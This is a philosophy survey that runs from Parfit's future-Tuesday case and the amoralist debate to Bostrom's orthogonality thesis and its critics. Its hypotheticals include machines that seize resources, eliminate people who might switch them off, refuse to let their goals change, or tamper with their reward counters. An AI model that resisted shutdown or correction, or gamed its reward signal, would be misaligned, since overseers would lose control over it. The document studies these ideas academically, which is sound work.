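From 2013 Smith offered a new argument, based on what an ideal agent needs. At any moment she depends on her later self not to interfere with her reasoning, so she must want not to interfere with it and to help herself reason well. Smith then argues that it would be arbitrary for the agent to have these desires about herself but not about everyone else. The torturer will ask why that is arbitrary. Korsgaard's argument also needed this step from one's own case to other people's.

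### Parfit's indifferent man and Street's defence of him

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for pains on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anybody. Beforehand, he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this indifference "a bare fact", in a passage quoted in the essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. The man doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that somebody else will feel it, and Parfit doesn't try to show that he is incoherent.

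The case counts against any theory on which reasons depend only on what informed and consistent people want. The man's preferences follow a clear rule and he has his facts right, so on such a theory he has good reason to choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought it obvious that he has no such reason, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. He concluded that some preferences are irrational in themselves. In *On What Matters* (2011) he used similar cases against Williams, whose view implies that a person may have no reason to avoid future agony if, after careful thought, he doesn't care about it.

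Williams had accepted a consequence of this kind in 1979. He says that someone who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health has no reason to take it, provided his indifference rests on no mistake and he couldn't reason his way out of it. He adds that we seldom know this about anyone, and usually suspect that at some level the person does want to be well. How strongly the Tuesday case counts against Williams therefore depends on how confident we are that the man in it is wrong, because Parfit offers little beyond the example to persuade someone who isn't already confident.

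The American philosopher Sharon Street disagreed, arguing in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the man, like Gibbard's Caligula, makes no mistake if he really is coherent. She distinguished two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation he has scheduled. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, his earlier and later selves are then in practical conflict, with the earlier ones planning to make the Tuesday self suffer. He no longer looks like one person with a strange but settled preference. In the other version, he is still indifferent when Tuesday arrives, and it is doubtful that he is in agony at all, since part of being in agony is minding it.

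The blog post proposes a third reading, in which, for example, a man screams on Tuesday and wants the pain to stop, but still thinks he chose well because it is only Tuesday. He is one person, and his preference stays the same even while he is in agony. Most people will find this preference as hard to defend as the original one. Street replies that we keep imagining a normal human who secretly cares. A creature that truly had these preferences would be very alien, and we have little reason to trust our feelings about what would be good for it.

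Even if Parfit is right that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, the torturer may still be rational, because the man in the example disregards his own pain, while the torturer disregards or seeks out other people's. An egoist who cares equally about every day of his own life doesn't make the man's mistake. Parfit believed that anyone's suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, but the Tuesday example doesn't establish that.

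### Whether the amoralist means what he says

A torturer who calmly says "Torture is wrong" and carries on is an amoralist, someone who recognises moral demands and doesn't care about them. The American philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to argue against moral internalism in 1986. We can apparently imagine such a person, and we take his question, "Why should I be moral?", seriously enough to look for an answer. If internalism were true, Brink argued, the person would be impossible and the question confused.

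Internalists answer that the amoralist isn't making a moral judgement. R. M. Hare had suggested in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas", so that "Torture is wrong" means only that others call torture wrong. Brink replied that an amoralist can disagree with everyone around him. He might conclude that eating meat is wrong although his neighbours all think it harmless, give good arguments for his conclusion, and still feel no motivation to stop eating it.

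That example rules out the simplest version of Hare's idea, but the internalist has another reply. An atheist can study canon law and work out that it forbids something the bishops allow. His conclusion is new and may well be right, yet he doesn't think he or anyone else ought to obey canon law. The man with the steak may be reasoning about morality from outside in the same way.

Smith, who defends a form of internalism, compared the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who uses a machine to apply colour words correctly. Some people will say that she understands "red" as well as anyone, and others that she doesn't fully understand it because she has never seen the colour. Her perfect accuracy in naming colours doesn't settle the disagreement. Likewise, the amoralist's correct use of "wrong" doesn't prove that he judges anything to be wrong.

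Later philosophers looked for real cases. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, are amoralists of this sort. They answer questions about right and wrong normally, but they behave badly and don't show the usual bodily responses to disturbing pictures. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the patients were mostly tested on what someone should do in an imaginary situation, and that we don't know what they judge when they have to act themselves. The evidence suggests, but doesn't yet establish, that the kind of person Brink described exists.

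The torturer could exist whether or not internalists are right. If they are, he can't sincerely judge that torture is wrong without feeling some motivation to refrain, but he may still know everything about what it does to his victims and want to torture them.

### What each of them must say about the torturer

| | Does he have a reason to stop? | Is he irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| Foot in 1972 | Not unless stopping would serve something he cares about | No, he is a villain |
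| Foot in 2001 | Yes | Yes, because reasoning well includes caring about justice |
| Williams | No, if he couldn't get there from anything he cares about | No, but he is cruel |
| Korsgaard | Yes, because he must value humanity | Yes, he hasn't thought through what he is committed to |
| Smith | Yes, if fully rational people would converge | Yes, on the same condition |
| Parfit | Yes, his victims' pain | Yes, his aim is irrational in itself |
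| Gibbard | Gibbard can say yes, but in doing so he expresses his own view of how to live | He isn't inconsistent |
| Street | No, and he may have most reason to go on | No |
| Brink | Perhaps not, since moral demands needn't give everyone a reason | Not necessarily |

Some of these differences are about the word "rational". In 1972 Foot used it for people who don't defeat their own purposes, and by that standard the torturer is rational because we described him that way. Parfit also called people irrational when they had aims they had strong reasons not to have. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon agrees with Parfit that people have reasons that don't depend on what they want, but reserves "irrational" for those who fail by their own standards. He can therefore agree with the early Foot that the torturer isn't irrational, while holding that the man has a decisive reason to stop. Williams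 later granted that opponents like Scanlon need only call such a man unreasonable.

Changing the word doesn't remove the disagreement about whether the victims' pain counts against what the torturer is doing, though that disagreement may still be partly about the word "reason". Stephen Finlay, in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), reads Williams as making a claim about the concept of a reason, that to believe something is a reason for you is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. Parfit meant a fact that simply counts in favour of an act, and he came to suspect that Williams didn't have this concept. But they also disagreed about whether there are any such facts, since Parfit thought the torturer was missing a truth that Williams thought didn't exist.

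Korsgaard and Smith hold that the torturer as described is impossible, because someone who made his desires fully coherent and kept reflecting would stop wanting to hurt people. No definition of "rational" or "reason" will settle their disagreement with the others on this point. Parfit doesn't need this claim, and the Tuesday case counts against it, since the man in it is consistent and well informed but still prefers the wrong thing. If reasoning means only getting the facts right and being consistent, Parfit has to accept the neutrality claim along with Williams and Street. He rejects it only if reasoning also includes recognizing what is worth wanting.

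None of these arguments is about how often intelligent people have bad goals. Smith's comes closest, because if full rationality would lead everyone to the same decent desires, we might expect better reasoners to be closer to having them already. But being partly rational needn't bring anyone closer to the desires of a perfect reasoner, just as a driver who follows half of a set of directions may end up further from the destination than one who stayed at home. In *On What Matters*, Parfit similarly hoped that people who knew all the facts and reasoned without distortion would come to hold similar beliefs about what matters, but an amoralist could share those beliefs.

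## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Parfit thought a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, and Street disagreed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom says we needn't decide between them, as long as we grant that the man could still be intelligent, in the sense of being superb at predicting what will happen and planning for it. Bostrom wanted to know what very capable machines might do, and he thought their skill mattered more for that than whether their goals were reasonable.

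### What Bostrom claims

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. His thesis is that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", which he explains as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

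The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent's goal also has to guide its decisions, and that may take some intelligence. A mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions depends on whether a goal is good or bad.

### Why clever villains are not enough

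Madoff and the doctors of law at Wannsee are enough to establish the compatibility claim, but Bostrom's thesis covers nearly every combination of ability and goal, including goals no human has ever had. He imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. If every mind above a certain level of intelligence wanted only power, the compatibility claim would still be true, but Bostrom's thesis would not.

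Bostrom thinks all human minds form a small cluster among the possible ones, so we can't establish the thesis by collecting examples of people. Even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, had nearly identical brains. Intelligent aliens would probably care about food, injury and offspring because they would have evolved, but a machine needn't care about any of these. Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, on old science-fiction covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive.

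Bostrom's best-known example is older than the thesis. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he describes well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a machine the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. He also suggests that such a machine could be better than us at moral thinking, but that its designers would still have to give it its original motivations.

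The paperclip machine would be dangerous even though it has no malice toward anyone. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom explains the danger by "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that only wanted digits of pi would benefit from more computers and would have a reason to get rid of people who might switch it off. This extends the amplification claim to ends that look harmless. Calculating pi is an innocent hobby for a student who also cares about other things, but in a superintelligence that gave no weight to anything else, it would be a bad final end because of what it leaves out, as Madoff's was.

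### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, a machine wouldn't acquire a new motive just by learning more. Bostrom welcomes this support but says he doesn't need it, and he describes three ways in which his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

1. Beliefs might motivate, but an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. A machine might feel some reluctance on learning that killing is wrong, and still want paperclips more.
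2. An agent could be as intelligent as you like without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. It might understand engineering perfectly and have no beliefs about what is right.
3. Someone might be able to build a powerful system so unlike us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and make it pursue any goal they chose.

Given these possibilities, refuting Hume wouldn't be enough to refute Bostrom. The thesis remains unproven, though, because each possibility describes a kind of agent and leaves open whether it could exist at every level of intelligence. The overriding desire is the easiest to accept, because many people have such desires. Nobody has yet described a mind without beliefs or desires in enough detail to judge whether it could pursue any goal.

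Bostrom makes a similar concession to moral realists. He allows for the possibility that moral facts exist, that any fully rational agent would understand them, and that anyone who understood them would be bound to act on them. But he argues that an agent could still be perfect at finding means to its ends while lacking the faculty for understanding moral facts. He therefore accepts the neutrality claim only for instrumental reason. Aristotle had already made the same claim about cleverness, and Kant about calculating reason.

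Bostrom goes further than earlier writers in what he thinks instrumental reason could achieve on its own. Plato's clever rogue could scheme his way into office, but Bostrom's agent could outdo every human at science, war and persuasion without any grasp of what is good. Someone who believes that the highest levels of ability require moral understanding disagrees with him about what can exist, and they would still disagree if they defined their terms the same way.

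### One set of predictions, two opposite goals

Decision theorists have a standard formula for choosing the best means to an end. It gives the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is a number measuring how much the agent values that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds up the results (the Σ). It then picks the action with the highest total.

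Suppose a doctor and a murderer have access to the same patient and agree about what each of three drugs would do. The doctor assigns 10 to the patient's recovery, 0 to his staying ill and −10 to his death, and the murderer assigns the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| | Recovers | Stays ill | Dies | Expected utility for the doctor | Expected utility for the murderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
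| Drug A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 6 | −6 |
| Drug B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 | −5 |
| Drug C | 10% | 30% | 60% | −5 | 5 |

The doctor chooses drug A and the murderer chooses drug C. A laboratory test then shows that the patient is allergic to drug A, which would give him a 10% chance of recovery, a 10% chance of staying ill and an 80% chance of death. The expected utility of drug A falls to −7 for the doctor, who switches to drug B, and rises to 7 for the murderer, who switches to drug A. The test improves both plans, as would any other gain in accuracy relevant to the choice. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in formal models of this kind, though he adds that the models leave out some features of real life.

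The formula sets no limits on U, so it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* But he also says that treating an agent as an expected utility maximiser is "undeniably a substantive assumption" about what instrumental rationality is. The agent must have definite probabilities and consistent preferences, and it must be able to calculate expected utilities.

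Most importantly, beliefs (P) and values (U) are separate parts of the formula, so we can replace U without changing P. The formula is therefore built on Hume's distinction between reason and passion and can't be used to prove it. Kant thought reason itself limits what we may value, and an equation without that limit doesn't show he was wrong. The example shows only that *if* an agent has this structure, its predictive skill serves any goal equally well.

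In real minds, intelligence and goals may not be fully separate. A doctor who cares about her patients may notice a slight change in someone's breathing that a murderer would miss. But a murderer who realised that such signs were useful could train himself to look for them.

### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, tried to defend the thesis even for minds whose goals aren't a separate component. *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) opens with scientists whose characters ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) and worse, but Armstrong says these examples only "hint" at his conclusion. He considers the thesis nontrivial because some people reject it. The mathematician András Kornai, for example, had taken up the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being.

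Armstrong says that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. For the rest he argues in three steps:

1. Highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist.
2. If humans can build AI of human ability, they can build it with almost any goal.
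3. The same holds for any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or through other machines.

For the first step, Armstrong uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks us to imagine a similar being that designs the best possible agent for its own goal, using only what our universe allows. If the being could succeed, such an agent can exist. Anyone who denies this has to name a goal for which no capable agent is possible, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to design one.

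AIXI supports this step less well than Armstrong first thought. In his 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that AIXI would work for any utility function. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that AIXI can maximise only a signal that reaches its senses, and the published paper makes a more cautious claim about rewards for measurable goals. The difference matters because an agent that maximises the reading on its paperclip counter may tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips.

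In his second step, Armstrong argues that a digital copy of someone's brain would have that person's goals, which could be those of a saint, a serial killer or a conceptual artist. For goals that no human has, he suggests building a system from two parts. One part's only goal is to survive. The other checks whether the number of paperclips is rising and punishes the first part if it isn't. He compares this to a corporation, whose employees may organise the logistics of a genocide because they want their salaries.

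Whether the combined system has paperclips as its final goal depends on what it means to have a goal. Armstrong says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the whole system meets that standard. But the thinking part would stop making paperclips as soon as it found a way to disarm the other part, so the goal might not survive if the thinking part became more intelligent. Armstrong answers that a threatened agent would soon adopt the goal as its own if it were anything like a human being, citing hostages who come to sympathise with their captors, but the hostages' behaviour is doubtful evidence for a claim about machines.

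The third step is mainly an argument against convergence, the view that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a few goals. Designers who wanted a machine to pursue some goal would try hard to stop it from drifting towards another. For convergence to be true, they would have to fail almost every time, even if they expected the problem.

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to an AI of human ability whose goal was to make paperclips. This AI would query the oracle about the results of possible actions, then choose whichever led to the most paperclips. Together the two would be a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal, so anyone who thinks such a thing is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle. This seems to be his best argument, because it puts predictions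 and goals in separate machines. But the smaller AI can't query the oracle about a plan it has never thought of, so for the argument to work, the oracle would have to suggest plans as well as assess them.

Armstrong admits his reasoning is weaker against the more modest view that some large categories of goals are out of reach. He says his arguments can't "prove" the thesis for machines that humans could build, though they make it more likely. In the draft, he claimed that if we can build superintelligence, we can build it with more or less any goal, but in the published version he claims only that there is "extremely little constraint" on its goals.

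### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky defends the thesis with another paperclip story. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, he supposes that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. We would still remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it could lead to better paperclip factories. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could think through the same questions without being paid.

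Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips for their own sake. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of achieving its goal. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

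The weak form could be true and the strong form false. For example, a machine might go on wanting paperclips only if something stopped it from seeing how pointless they are, and this limitation might also make it a poor scientist. Yudkowsky thinks it would not. Even if a paperclip maximiser had no curiosity of its own, it need not miss discoveries. If we can see that curiosity leads to more paperclips, a more intelligent agent could see it too, and would do the research for that reason.

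He also argues that the agent would have no reason to change its goal. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill if he took it. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would foresee that caring about people would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom makes the same point but mentions exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, for example, so that others would trust it enough to make a deal. He also notes that people who decide to have a child often expect to end up loving someone they don't yet care about.

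The Gandhi argument works for an agent that knows what it wants and controls how it changes. Gandhi can refuse a pill, but he couldn't so easily refuse the slow effects of age, experience and the people around him, which don't require his permission. The argument therefore doesn't show that an agent's goals will stay the same while someone else is still training it.

Yudkowsky offers a more general argument from the number of possible minds. If a million bits were enough to describe a mind, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and so that many chances for *some* mind to want paperclips. He concedes that the same reasoning suggests that some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind would presumably be bad at building things, so the argument doesn't establish that an agent could want paperclips and also be competent, and he relies on the other arguments for that.

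Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in the strong form of the thesis. According to Arbital, Christiano took seriously the possibility that only some goals would be stable in a powerful system, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them.

### Possible, as easy to build, likely to be built

Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible, which is consistent with some goals being harder to build into a machine than others. He says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent. He also thinks it would probably be "technically easier" to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values.

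Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis denies any extra difficulty in "the existence of" an agent with a given goal. This sounds like a claim that all achievable goals are equally easy to build in, and he once worded it that way. The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* shows that he used to write "creating" instead of "the existence of". The new wording is better because his arguments are about how well the agent would work once it existed, and an agent that works well could still be hard to build.

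We can't infer from either form which machines people are *likely* to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* explains that by "extremely little constraint" Armstrong seems to mean that very few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible, but readers may naturally take him to mean that all pairings are about equally likely. The orthogonality thesis could still be true even if a team's method gave a machine the goal they intended 99 times out of 100, because the team could have intended a different goal.

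Armstrong expects real teams to aim at a narrow range of goals, with varying success. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to them not to rely on high intelligence to produce good goals. In the draft, he added that people will be able to say which goals are likely once they learn how AI will actually work, and that until then they can't rule many out. That is reasonable, but not knowing how goals are distributed is no evidence that they are distributed evenly.

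Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do make a claim about likelihood. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that superintelligences built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or shape. Supporting this claim requires evidence about how training works, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide. The thesis doesn't imply the no-tendency claim either.

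### What these authors take from Hume

Bostrom and Armstrong use different parts of Hume's philosophy. Bostrom uses his theory of motivation and cites modern defenders of it, including Michael Smith. Smith is a surprising choice, because he accepts that motivation requires desire but expects fully rational people to end up with the same desires. A person can therefore accept Hume's theory of motivation without accepting that reason has no effect on our ends. Armstrong cites the *Treatise* and calls the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's view of reason and morality, but narrower, since it concerns only intelligence and final goals.

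Yudkowsky quotes Hume's line about the scratched finger and the passage on "is" and "ought", and treats them as expressions of one principle. They are separate arguments, but his own argument relies on very little of either. He argues that an agent can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce without considering what anyone ought to do, so it could kill us for our atoms without having any opinion about the value of human life. He and Soares make a similar point in *Orthogonality*, a dialogue between birds who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird says that an alien with other aims wouldn't be disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct.

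For this reason Yudkowsky denies that the thesis makes morality relative, but he thinks it contradicts the view that knowing what is right must motivate every being that knows it. Bostrom is more cautious and says the thesis and that view could both be true, since a machine might be unable to learn what is right.

Bostrom and Armstrong don't cite Schopenhauer, Adorno or Horkheimer, and Yudkowsky's article doesn't mention them either.

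## Objections to the orthogonality thesis and the replies

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser could kill us for our atoms without having any opinion about the value of human life. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine able to do this would never consider whether human life has value. This doubt underlies their objection that the case for fearing superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses.

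### Whether a machine that outwits us would question its goals

Müller and Cannon accept that intelligence can go with any goal if "intelligence" means skill at finding means to a given goal. But programs that play Go better than any human have this skill and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A game-playing machine becomes dangerous only when it can reason about things outside the game. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that more electricity and computing power would improve its play. Müller and Cannon think a machine that can reason this broadly has general intelligence, and they see no reason why it would not also ask whether winning at chess matters.

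They illustrate this with a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. The same people don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligence could certainly consider moral thoughts such as "killing everyone is bad". Whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true, since more intelligent agents are also better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether "killing everyone is bad" is true depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leading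 to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad, other things being equal. If it means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on anyway, because it does not care about the Ten Commandments.

One objection is that the line between thoughts about how to achieve a goal and thoughts about what is morally right is arbitrary. The reply is that the line depends on what the machine can use to achieve its goal. A machine that wants to win a game can use any thought about what helps it win. It may also be able to use the fact that stabbing hurts, since a frightened opponent might resign. But it can't use the thought that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. This reply assumes that nothing is bad in a sense that gives every agent a reason not to do it, whatever the agent wants, and moral realists may dispute that.

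Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that questions its goal and wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It can judge this only by the number of paperclips, so it should normally keep its goal, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argued. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

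Müller and Cannon can point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't do the same. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal, and it had really wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But this answer fits anything the machine might do, so no change of mind could count against it. Häggström later conceded that his reasoning is a bit circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible.

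Dung, who also thinks that the ability to revise a goal gives no motive to do so, has two other explanations of the human case. One is that our final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. On that view, a banker who leaves his job to nurse the dying has only found a new way to satisfy an old drive, but it is hard to say which one. The other is that people and machines may differ, because a machine's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. The second explanation is more plausible. It gives up the claim that no mind could reason its way to a new final goal, and makes the answer depend on the machine's design.

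Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation is therefore only partly right. The argument can use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at reaching goals in the full range of real situations, including those that require an excellent grasp of ethics and of how people will act on it. They are right that this definition alone cannot establish the orthogonality thesis. But to refute the thesis, they would have to show that a mind with such broad abilities *must* revise a bad goal, and their evidence is that humans sometimes do. They also say that they could well be wrong, and that a highly capable machine with merely instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

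### What would follow if there are moral truths

Häggström admits that a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips might abandon it if three conditions all held: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical about it. The third condition is stronger than ordinary moral internalism, under which other desires can outweigh moral motivation.

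Many philosophers accept some of the premises. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey that Dung cites, about 65% of the specialists favoured realism and 41% favoured internalism. Based on these totals alone, the share who favoured both could be anywhere from 6.5% to 41%, and it would be about 27% if the two opinions were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below 27%.

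An online post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, estimated the share from individual philosophers' published survey answers. It counted everyone as a supporter of the thesis unless they accepted all three of realism, internalism and cognitivism (the view that moral judgements state facts), and came to 66%. Readers objected that a philosopher could reject the thesis on other grounds, and that many respondents had probably thought only of human beings when answering the question about motivation. The author agreed and said the right figure might be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

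A popular version of the realist argument has a weaker conclusion, that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* starts from the premise that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs. If there are moral truths, these agents should tend to have true moral beliefs too, and believing that something is wrong is both a very good reason and a motive not to do it.

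Despite the title, this conclusion is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible. If the argument works, it counts against the no-tendency claim. The doubtful step is from true beliefs in general to true *moral* beliefs. Defenders of this step often compare morality with mathematics. They say a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and they see no reason why it would miss the moral truths. But errors in calculus would make the machine's rockets miss their targets, whereas false moral beliefs wouldn't. Checking for contradictions may not help the machine either, because many incompatible moral outlooks seem to be internally consistent. A follower of Parfit can say that a cleverer mind would see more clearly what is worth wanting, but then has to give some reason to think that this kind of insight is part of intelligence and doesn't just happen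 to accompany it in some people.

Dung attacks a later step in the argument. He says that even if a superintelligence could learn the moral truths, strict internalism only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a guild ruled that only people who love food count as chefs, cooks who didn't love food would lose the title, but the rule wouldn't make them love it. Likewise, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist will say that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

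A realist might answer that a machine unable to make sincere moral judgements would lack some knowledge, and so would not surpass us in every field. Perhaps it wouldn't deserve the name "superintelligence". But it could still predict what any good person would say about any case, and it would be just as good at science and war. For this answer to count against the thesis, the realist has to show that a machine without moral motives would be worse at something besides making moral judgements. In addition, many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

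Even if all of Häggström's conditions held, the result might not be good for us. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what would happen if morality required us to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on this requirement would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. We would all die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom proposed setting aside the Milky Way for us and letting the rest of the accessible universe become hedonium.

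There are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström thinks of an agent's goal as something that may shift over time until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is right. There might instead be some intermediate number of stable goals, as Christiano also suspected. Designers would then have to find out which ones are acceptable and give the machine a starting goal close to one of those. Nobody has shown that minds work like this, but philosophers on both sides have mostly argued about the two extremes and have little evidence against the cases in between.

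### Whether learning about people makes us care about them

According to Dung, anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Peter Railton comes closer to this than the realists do. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) suggests that moral learning and learning about ordinary facts have a "root connection". If he is right, removing the moral part from a highly intelligent machine would damage the rest of its intelligence.

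His evidence comes mainly from young children. By nine months, infants can tell what other people are trying to do. In their second year they will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward, and they share what they gain from working with someone. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. Adults don't need to teach them much of this explicitly.

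Railton explains it by how infants learn. A baby can't check whether her eyes are reliable before she uses them, so she has to start by trusting them and correct her mistakes as she goes. She has to trust other people in the same way, because if she waited for proof that they were trustworthy, she would never have the experiences that could provide it. This initial trust also makes language and cooperation possible. Two-year-old humans working alone solve problems about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, but they also spontaneously team up on jobs that need several roles and share the proceeds. Railton thinks much of what we call an individual's intelligence depends on this. He expects the same of machines. For example, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each kept their data for private advantage.

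This account makes it plausible that we need trust in order to learn, but we can trust something without caring about it. The baby trusts her eyes without being concerned for their welfare, and a spy can rely on an informant he plans to betray. Railton says that a machine could take other people's interests into account without having human feelings, if it gives "intrinsic weight" to their goals when it compares its options. But the coherent torturer refuses to give their goals this weight, and he may still predict their behaviour as accurately as anyone.

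Dung objects that Railton has confused moral reasoning with moral goals. That isn't quite fair, because Railton defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as an ability both to detect what matters and to *respond* to it appropriately. The better criticism is that he has stronger evidence for the detecting than for the responding. Understanding other people helps anyone who has to live among them. Children also tend to be kind, but evolution and their parents may have given them kindness separately from that understanding.

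Railton anticipates the objection that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and successful. He replies that they exploit a community of people who share knowledge, which is different from building one. This is a good reply about whole societies, since a world of liars would learn very little. It is less convincing about a single agent, who can live well among honest people without being honest himself, like Hume's sensible knave. A community can also cooperate closely at the expense of outsiders, and Railton acknowledges that children come to favour people they see as members of their own group.

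Railton ends by saying that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that superintelligent machines should be able to see this. If our value as partners is their only reason to spare us, they are like Kant's intelligent devils, who behave well as long as it benefits them. A machine might also learn as much by cooperating with thousands of copies of itself as with us.

Railton's hypothesis is a stronger objection to the no-tendency claim than to the orthogonality thesis, at least for some populations. He gives a reason to expect that among creatures that learn by depending on one another for years, as children do, more capable learners will be somewhat more decent. The faint link between callousness and lower intelligence is weak evidence for the same conclusion. When he extends this to machines, he adds that it holds "especially if we've had the sense to enable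 them to grow up socially". His argument is therefore mostly advice about how to bring up machines, and it gives little reason to expect good conduct from a machine that learned in some other way.

### Goals that nobody could write down in full

The American philosopher Steve Petersen thinks Bostrom's division between goals and reasoning fails when the goals are complicated. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether paperclips 20 nanometres long count, and whether paperclips count if they could never hold paper because all the paper and people have become paperclips. He argues that no programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

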